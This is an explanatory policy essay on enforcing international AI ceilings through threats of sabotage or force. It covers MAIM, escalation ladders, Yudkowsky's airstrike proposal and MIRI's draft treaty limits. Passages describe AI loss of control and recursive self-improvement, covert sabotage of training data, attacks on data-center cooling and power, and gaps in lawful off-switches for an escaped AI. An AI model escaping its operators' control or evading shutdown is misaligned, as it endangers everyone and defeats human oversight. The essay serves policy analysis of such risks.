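# Deterring AI Projects That Exceed a Ceiling by Threat of Sabotage or Force

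## AI ceilings and the basic logic of deterrence

An AI ceiling is a limit on AI development that states can agree on or some can impose on others. It is usually meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) while nobody knows how to control it or who would hold the power it brings. Anyone who proposes a ceiling must also say what should happen when a state or company exceeds it.

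A country can enforce a ceiling within its own borders through ordinary law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would create a federal agency to monitor developers and set penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. Its measures against laboratories abroad are much weaker: international agreements, coordination with allies, and export controls.

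*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the fact that states have no central authority above them and so rely on their own strength for safety. A government that discovers a foreign project above the ceiling can protest, restrict trade, or threaten sabotage or force. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects. In a 2023 article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the parties to a moratorium to be willing to bomb a rogue data center. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) takes that article as its starting point.

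### What a ceiling can limit

Developers create frontier AI systems, the most capable of their time, through very large training runs. In the first stage, called pretraining, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and corrects the weights until the network predicts the data well. Further training turns the network into a useful assistant or agent, and software built around the finished model can extend its abilities further. All of this requires compute, the computing power of specialized chips. Frontier developers keep thousands of these chips in data centers, where a single run can last for months. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone who steals it can run the model on other chips.

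A ceiling on training compute would cap the operations that go into one run, or the number of chips in one place. Chips are physical objects with a supply chain, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare their strategic weight to that of uranium in the nuclear era. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also favors limits at this level, on advanced chip fabrication or on the concentration of compute in data centers. The trouble is that developers keep learning to do more with the same chips. What matters for capability is effective compute:

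effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency doubles every year, a fixed cap on physical compute allows eight times as much effective compute after three years. Whoever sets the cap would have to halve it every year to keep the limit on effective compute constant.

A capability ceiling directly restricts the abilities that make AI dangerous. Sanders and Casar would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This ceiling is well below superintelligence as defined above, since even an AI that only matched human performance would be banned. A capability ceiling can also change over time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a specified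 capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Capability ceilings are hard to apply in practice because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

The remaining option is to ban a type of research. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gave fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as an example of a red line. He calls this an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design the next generation without human researchers. Such a ban would forbid this use of large models but leave the models themselves legal.

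### Loss of control and dominance

Two fears motivate most ceilings. One is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues list an intelligence recursion as one way this could happen. A careless project would endanger every state, including those that had no part in it.

The other fear is that the project succeeds, and that a state in control of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this advantage. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state could, for instance, wreck a rival's critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon while the rival's nuclear deterrent stayed intact. Under a "strategic monopoly", the nuclear balance would no longer hold.

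*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is more skeptical that AI would give a state dominance. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks. It argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power more cheaply than it could gain them by other means, and that it could sometimes fail to do so.

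A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to stop every project, including its own, while one that fears foreign dominance has a reason to stop only its rival's, and perhaps to speed up its own. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, expresses both fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants development to slow down but rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

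Hendrycks and colleagues think both fears give states a motive to sabotage a rival's AI project, because the project endangers them however it ends. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a danger that may arise later, rather than pre-emptive, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program.

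### How a threat deters

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by threatening consequences if they take it. David Abecassis explains the terms in his MIRI essay through American efforts to keep China from invading Taiwan. The United States is the deterrer. The red line, the act that triggers a response, is the start of a large-scale attack on the island, though American policy leaves this partly implicit, an approach called "strategic ambiguity". The threat is possible military intervention and severe economic damage. It is credible to the extent that Beijing believes the United States can carry it out and would do so despite the harm to itself.

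Weapons for Taiwan's own forces would deter by denial, because they make an invasion more likely to fail. Sanctions deter by punishment, because they are supposed to leave China worse off even if the invasion succeeds. The same distinction applies to AI. Sabotage that ruins a training run is denial, and a strike on ports or factories that have nothing to do with AI is punishment. Abecassis, drawing on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, argues that denial, where it is credible, tends to be more stable and less escalatory than punishment.

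Compellence uses a threat to make a state stop or undo something, while deterrence only has to keep it from starting. Compellence is usually harder because the government has to change course in view of its rivals and its own public, whereas a deterred government does nothing and can claim it never meant to act. Since frontier AI development is already under way, the type of threat needed depends on where the ceiling is set. Deterrence suits a ceiling well above today's systems, but a ceiling at or below them requires compellence, because companies would have to abandon projects they have already paid for. Demanding that a rival open its data centers to inspectors is also compellence.

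### Mutual Assured Destruction and the second strike

The name MAIM imitates MAD, or Mutual Assured Destruction, in which any nuclear attack would bring nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues say MAD is part of the reason nuclear states have so far avoided annihilation.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) rests on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If one side could destroy all of the other's missiles by surprise, the victim's threat of retaliation would be empty. In a crisis, the weaker side would have a reason to fire first, before it lost its weapons, and the stronger side, knowing this, might want to strike even sooner. Hidden submarines and mobile launchers remove these incentives because some of them would survive any attack. The surviving share can be small. If one in twenty of 300 warheads survives, the victim can still threaten fifteen cities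 with the fifteen that remain, and it is hard to think of a war aim worth that loss.

Advanced AI could undermine a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that creates a "transparent ocean" by locating nuclear submarines, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, and missile defenses good enough to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. A state with all of these could attack without fearing retaliation, so a nuclear power might treat a rival's AI project as a threat to its survival.

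The analogy with MAD fails on timing, though. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked, since its second-strike forces guarantee that it can still retaliate. A state that threatens an AI project has to act before the project finishes, because afterwards its rival may be able to disarm it. MAD also deters by punishment, whereas MAIM relies mainly on denial, so its threat is only as strong as the attacker's ability to ruin the project.

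### Seven conditions for successful deterrence

Abecassis condenses deterrence theory into a checklist. Put in terms of a rival state and a red line, the conditions in MIRI's essay are these:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterrer is able to carry out the threat.
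5. The rival believes that the deterrer is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival's decisions respond to costs and benefits.

Nearly every dispute about threatening AI projects is over one of these. The seventh requires only that leaders take consequences into account, not that they be perfectly rational.

The sixth is harder to meet for AI than for most things states try to deter, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let G be the value of success to the rival, K the price of the attempt, and q the chance, as the rival judges it, that sabotage will come and will end the project. A rival that goes by expected value carries on as long as

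(1 − q) × G > K

If the prize is worth ten times the project's cost, denial alone deters only when q is above 90 percent; if it is worth a hundred times the cost, q must exceed 99 percent. Punishment lowers the required q by adding to the right-hand side of the inequality. Governments are often risk-averse, as Abecassis points out, and may give up at a lower q. But they may also believe that a rival will get there first if they hold back, which makes G enormous. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, so he thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, with a much higher risk of escalation.

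### Where policy stands in December 2026

No government appears to have adopted a ceiling so far, but demand for the means to set one has grown in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter did not ask for a ceiling. It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The reason given in the letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is that competition pressures every company and every country not to slow down alone.

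Amodei went further in November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five principles he wants in US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human guidance), and pacing of the frontier. The speed limits come closest to a ceiling on research. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. These measures slow AI development but don't set a maximum level of capability.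 Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills proposed in the United States and the United Kingdom. The White House has taken a lighter approach. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), not a reference to superintelligence in the technical sense.

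The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*, also noted that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel could one day carry a warning about a red line, but the red line would have to be set first.

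No government appears to have openly threatened force over a ceiling either. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why the world did not yet see threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. In August 2026 CNAS was still advising US policymakers to run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Plans for covert sabotage would be secret, so public silence is weak evidence that none exist. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, citing the relative ease of sabotage. A rival might infer the threat from that ease alone, even though no government has declared it.

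## Mutual threats of sabotage between rival states

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the case for MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Researchers at RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) raised objections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends MAIM more fully and changes the argument in a few places.

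### The argument

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether or not the rival could control it.
2. AI projects are easier to disrupt than to defend.
3. States will therefore disrupt a project that comes close to superintelligence, or threaten to.
4. Racing to superintelligence therefore does not pay, and a state that understands this will not try.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could keep inventing and fielding weapons faster than its rivals could respond. The threat to the rivals' survival therefore does not depend on any particular weapon. The leading state might promise to use its advantage peacefully, but in their example, Russia would hardly stake its existence on an American promise. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of IAPS, explains that the usual international pressures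 can no longer hold a state to its word once it has a decisive strategic advantage. If the developers instead lose control of their AI, even their allies are in danger.

Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford had objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither could pull far enough ahead to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. Hendrycks gave figures in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, but that with an AI that does research well, it might have 100,000 world-class ones working around the clock at 100 times human speed. Progress would not speed up in proportion, because experiments still need chips and time, but even a tenfold speedup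 would fit a decade of research into a year.

Superintelligence might fail to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Delaney similarly argues that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. But according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), rivals might accept a risk of nuclear escalation to stop an American project even if nobody knew whether a decisive advantage was technically possible. That makes the first premise easier to defend, because governments act on what they fear, but it now requires leaders to take superintelligence seriously before anyone has built it.

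The second premise is better supported. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. It also depends on a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. The companies also guard their secrets poorly. In July 2026 a security startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*), and a national intelligence service could presumably do more. In the interview, Hendrycks also suggested that Beijing could extort information from Chinese researchers at American labs who have family at home. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that closing all these gaps would take years and slow a developer down a lot.

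Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they need little excuse to use these openings to do the same with AI. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete. Bombing a civilian data center in peacetime is far outside today's norms, but norms can change, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it would be self-defense.

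If interference is nearly certain, a state that races pays for a project it will never finish. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a rival loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this objection, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied with a weaker claim. They say that even if a rival races regardless, threats tied to an intelligence recursion would push it toward less dangerous methods, and protecting itself would use up part of its research budget. If it also refused to negotiate, they add, other states would know its intentions. These would be real gains, but a threat that only slows a rival and reveals its intentions has not deterred it. The states making the threat would still have to decide how far to escalate.

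### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney separates MAIM into a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that threats and acts of sabotage will keep any state from building superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that this would be the safest likely path, and that governments should try to make it stable. One can accept either without the other. Someone might expect the sabotage but think it would end in nuclear war, or want mutual restraint but doubt that anyone would dare enforce it.

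Hendrycks and his coauthors have given different accounts of when MAIM becomes the default. In the paper, they wrote that it already is. In a TIME op-ed that week, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expected it to "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. In the interview, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, not how China was thinking at the time. These statements are consistent if the vulnerability already exists and states become aware of it later. But deterrence depends on awareness, so "already the default" is too strong. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

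Delaney puts odds on the descriptive claim, for a case in which the United States leads and China does the sabotage:

| Condition | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the US alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay US development by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
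| All three | about 25% |

These estimates are one analyst's judgments, and he doesn't claim more for them, but they show how a chain of plausible steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. For the conclusion to have even odds, each of the three steps would have to be about 80 percent likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They expect states to feel an urge to sabotage one another in any race to superintelligence, and they want rules to govern how states act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about the race, because poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would push states toward premature attacks with or without a doctrine. A country such as Russia might even prefer all-out preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

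This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger of the race, but it does not settle whether a declared policy of sabotage would help or hurt. Delaney thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause could accept a good deal of escalation risk to get one, but someone more afraid of nuclear winter would not.

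### Disabling a project in advance

Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with mutual assured destruction (MAD) a teaching device and base their argument on features of AI itself. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state disables a rival's project in advance instead of retaliating, and they compare this to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program.

They argue that MAIM therefore does not need attribution. A government has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a developer loses a failed training run whoever caused the failure, and the risk of losing another can discourage the next attempt. The September essay is clearer on this point than the earlier TIME op-ed, which said that a destabilizing project should "provoke retaliation".

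Hendrycks and Khoja also want the early attacks to show a rival how worried other states are and how much further they will go, which anonymous sabotage can fail to do. A developer who mistakes the damage for a software fault won't notice the warning, and one who blames the wrong country will misjudge which state is threatening it. MAIM therefore needs attribution when an attack is meant as a warning, though not when it only has to break something.

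MAIM also has a more modest aim than MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay superintelligence for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of responses from mild to severe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe five rungs.

The lowest level is espionage, which a government can use to learn how far a rival has come and what to target in an attack, without damaging anything. Hendrycks wants the United States to spy more on foreign AI programs. He doubts that China needs to do more, since American AI companies are already "basically an open book".

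Covert sabotage is the next step in escalation. Insiders or hackers interfere with the data, the weights or the training process so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. If the sabotage works well, the developers may mistake it for their own error and spend months looking for the cause.

An overt cyberattack gives up concealment in return for a larger effect. It could target a data center's cooling systems or the surrounding power plants. Hendrycks prefers such attacks to missiles and said in the interview that one can "just disable the surrounding power plant". That may not be enough to shut down the data center. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centers lost their connection to the grid and kept running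 on backup power. An attacker would also have to disable the backup, or keep the grid supply down until the backup ran out.

A kinetic attack on the data center itself is the next rung up. Hendrycks and colleagues include it because a desperate government might consider it, but they think it is probably unnecessary. Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless". All the rungs up to this one work by denial.

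The last rung, broader hostilities, turns to punishment, and here the ladders that already exist for conventional and nuclear conflict come into play.

Few AI capabilities would justify escalating far. Hendrycks argues that an AI with expert skill in virology is dangerous mainly because terrorists could use it, so the great powers share an interest in keeping it from them and have little reason to sabotage each other over it. An AI that could locate nuclear submarines would justify escalating further, as would an intelligence recursion.

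### A recursion in Beijing

The TIME op-ed describes a scenario in which China is close to building recursively improving superintelligence before American labs do, and the United States threatens cyberattacks on China's data centers. The scenario ends there, but the escalation ladder suggests how events might continue.

Suppose Beijing turns its AI research over to 100,000 automated researchers running in three large data centers and expects superintelligence in a year. American spies learn within weeks that people no longer direct the experiments. Washington privately tells Beijing what it knows and says it will not let the project finish. It also offers to stop comparable work at home, but Beijing denies everything.

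In the third month, training runs begin to fail. Chinese engineers find altered data, restore an older copy and cut the data centers off from outside networks, which delays them by two months. They then resume training, so Washington shuts down the cooling at one site, openly takes responsibility and repeats its offer. Chinese leaders have now lost time and equipment, and their public knows it. They can accept inspectors, or they can move the work to the other two sites and warn that a missile on Chinese soil would mean war. If they move the work, Washington has to decide whether to carry out its threat.

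MAIM succeeds if Beijing foresees all this and never starts. The ladder helps by raising q, Beijing's estimate of the chance that sabotage will come and end the project. Suppose Beijing thinks covert sabotage, an overt cyberattack and a missile strike each have a 60 percent chance of ending the project, and treats these chances as independent. The chance that all three fail is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, so q is 93.6 percent. That is above the 90 percent needed to deter Beijing when success is worth ten times what the attempt costs, so Beijing stays out.

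If Beijing sees an even chance that Washington will lose its nerve after the covert stage, q is the average of 60 and 93.6 percent, or 76.8 percent, and Beijing goes ahead. The ladder makes denial more reliable only to the extent that the rival believes the attacker will carry out the later stages. The stages' chances of success are also unlikely to be independent, since a project that survives a serious cyberattack has probably prepared for other attacks too.

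Beijing's response would also depend on what Washington offered in return. If Washington sabotaged Chinese projects while its own laboratories kept racing ahead, Beijing would have strong reason to fight back. Delaney considers the reverse case, in which Beijing threatens American projects. He expects that a state frightened enough to attack would also agree to limit its own work if its rival slowed down, which would make it easier for the rival to give in.

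### Keeping the standoff stable

Much could go wrong in that sequence without either government wanting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to prevent this.

If sabotage cut off cooling at a Chinese data center, Chinese leaders might mistake it for the start of a general attack. They would be more likely to interpret the sabotage correctly if Washington had already declared an escalation ladder, stating which steps it would take in response to an intelligence recursion and in what order. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with deliberately ambiguous red lines and let governments clarify them in continuing talks, though critics doubt that this is clear enough.

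The United States has not settled how it would respond to sabotage of its own AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a posture against theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a shorter, less specific declaration for adversaries. The declaration would give rivals some of the clarity that Hendrycks wants, but its purpose would be to discourage China from sabotaging American projects, whereas MAIM depends on those projects staying vulnerable to Chinese sabotage.

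A power plant that supplies a data center may also supply hospitals and homes, so an attack on it could harm civilians. Hendrycks borrows the Cold War idea of city avoidance, under which the superpowers would aim nuclear weapons at each other's military bases rather than cities. If the largest data centers and their power supplies were far from towns, an attack would kill fewer people and the victim would be under less pressure to retaliate.

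Hendrycks and colleagues ask states not to make their AI projects impervious to sabotage by a superpower. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 rested on similar reasoning. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, and each accepted being vulnerable to retaliation so that the other would not panic. A data center that no rival could sabotage would alarm rivals in the same way as a strong missile defense, because its owner could go on to build superintelligence undisturbed.

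Another reason not to harden AI projects against sabotage is that it could force rivals to choose between giving in and bombing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

Limiting computer security is harder than limiting missile defense by treaty, because good computer security also keeps out criminals and terrorists, while a missile defense system is useful against little besides missiles. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarizes the same strategy, calls for guarding model weights like classified intelligence. The strategy therefore requires security strong enough to stop a terrorist group but weak enough to let in a great power. A company cannot easily aim for that level, especially when AI is improving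 the tools of small hacking groups.

**Transparency.** A government that cannot see into a rival's project has to guess what is happening there, and a frightened government may guess badly. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let states check on each other's forces through unarmed observation flights. For AI, governments could verify where chips are and what large data centers are using them for. Knowing that no recursion is under way would remove the main reason to attack.

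**AI-assisted inspection.** Inspectors inside a data center could see a company's most valuable secrets, which no developer wants to show a competitor. An AI system might inspect instead, with access to the code and records but permission to report only whether the project has broken the rules. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, which would be hard to justify while developers cannot yet fully verify how their own models behave.

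**Joint off-switches.** Rival states could agree in advance on a procedure for halting each other's projects without hacking a cooling system or firing a missile. Engineers could reverse the shutdown if the alarm proved false. Little of this exists even within one country. Colgan and colleagues found that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly. A switch that China could also use would require new equipment, new laws and a much friendlier relationship between the two countries.

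These measures differ in how much cooperation they require. The United States could declare an escalation ladder on its own, and companies could build their next data centers in the desert, but inspections and off-switches need a rival's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and describe minimal forms of MAIM that work without treaties and more stable forms that include verification and enforcement.

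### Why not a moratorium or a monopoly?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because they think states would not keep to it. Its supporters usually want a halt once AI reaches some dangerous capability, such as expert hacking, but armed forces want those capabilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own, and some state would eventually attempt a recursion unless there were a threat of force.

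*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) disputes part of this. It uses game theory to model the choices of rival superpowers and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence need not go against a state's self-interest, although there seems to be little room for one at present. If leaders came to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves even if they built it first, they would have much less reason to cheat, but they would still want to check on one another. Hendrycks objects to a moratorium that rests on trust, but one that rests on inspections, with sabotage for violators, would look much like the stable form of MAIM.

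The other alternative is to seek a monopoly on AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would provoke the attacks it needs to avoid. Satellites would detect an enormous data center in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. They see no reason why China would wait quietly while the United States either gained power over it or lost control of the AI. Hendrycks added in the interview that the Chinese and American labs had drawn much closer over the previous year, so neither country could count on the long lead that a monopoly requires.

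### From threats to verified cooperation

Hendrycks expects companies to go as fast as competition requires until governments step in. He wants states to keep competing in less dangerous ways, such as by trying to make better chips, robots or drones. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise remained rivals after both had given up hope of a nuclear monopoly.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence would lead to cooperation during this standoff. States do not accept foreign inspectors without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage gives them one, because rivals who can see what a government is doing are less likely to sabotage its data centers out of mistaken fear. Governments could begin with the espionage and cyber weapons they already have, then add chip tracking and inspections and come to rely mainly on those. The threat of sabotage would remain as a way to enforce whatever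 they agreed.

The same threat also gives a state reason to hide its work or protect it better, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it will choose openness. Much depends on how good verification becomes. A state would have little reason to hide a project if inspectors could reliably find it, but Delaney warns that otherwise each side would be under pressure to break out first.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to end eventually. They hope that wealth from ordinary AI will ease relations between the great powers, which might then undertake an intelligence recursion together. The recursion would proceed slowly under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

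## Force as the last resort behind a treaty or coalition

Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats of sabotage to come first and lead to verified agreements. Other proposals start with the agreement. States would agree on a ceiling, publish it and keep to it themselves. If a project exceeded the ceiling, they would use force only after milder measures had failed.

### Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal

In early 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in TIME, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that six months was far too short. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could well take 30 years or more, and that a failed first attempt would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the failure. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for militaries. Governments would shut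 down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

The line about airstrikes comes at the end of this list. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence services found a country outside the agreement building a large cluster, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to say publicly that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would accept some risk of one to stop large training runs.

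Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* took its headline from that ranking, and other critics accused Yudkowsky of wanting to drop nuclear bombs on data centers. He answered that he had meant conventional strikes. He would accept the risk that the target might retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he still supports the taboo on using them first.

Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He compares the force behind a treaty to the force behind tax law, which people can foresee and avoid by paying. He wants enforcement to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He argues that private violence has none of these qualities and would not work anyway. If one AI company disappeared, the others would buy its share of the chips,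 and only states can make a ban hold everywhere.

Yudkowsky's test case is North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear weapons. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would take that risk. Someone who shares his fear of superintelligence could still hesitate, because the nuclear risk has to be weighed against the chance that this particular data center would produce superintelligence, which might be tiny for a poor country with stolen chips. Yudkowsky would set the limit low anyway, because nobody knows how much further development can go before it becomes fatal.

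He spells out the threat in advance because he thinks wars often start when a government fails to foresee how others will respond. He cites one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Britain's politely worded warnings sounded conciliatory.

Many critics object to threatening countries that never signed the treaty. Suppose Uganda trained a large model to cure a disease that was killing its people. Foreign governments would order it to stop, under a rule it had no part in making, and bomb it if it refused. Yudkowsky concedes that most treaties bind only their members and that striking an outsider would be extraordinary, though he cites Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He argues that a ban with voluntary exceptions would not save anyone. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

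### The limits in the MIRI agreement

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization, turned the idea into legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

The agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Developers could do any training run below 10²² FLOP without approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The limit for further training of a finished model would be 10²³ FLOP.

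These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit set too high could be catastrophic.

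States would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each is rated at 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them would have to run continuously at full speed for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who wanted to cheat faster would need more chips than the agreement allows outside monitored facilities.

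Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would fit under the cap in just over two years. The agreement therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research that would undermine verification. Its drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want the halt to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

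### From suspicion to force

Suppose China suspects that an American company is secretly training a model above the limit. Under the agreement, the dispute would go through these stages:

1. China gathers evidence. Both countries run their own verification programs, using satellites and other intelligence, and the coalition's technical staff must give them everything they collect. Whistleblowers can ask for asylum.
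2. China notifies the United States, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
3. If the explanation is unconvincing, China can ask the Executive Council, which governs the coalition, for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the United States has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.
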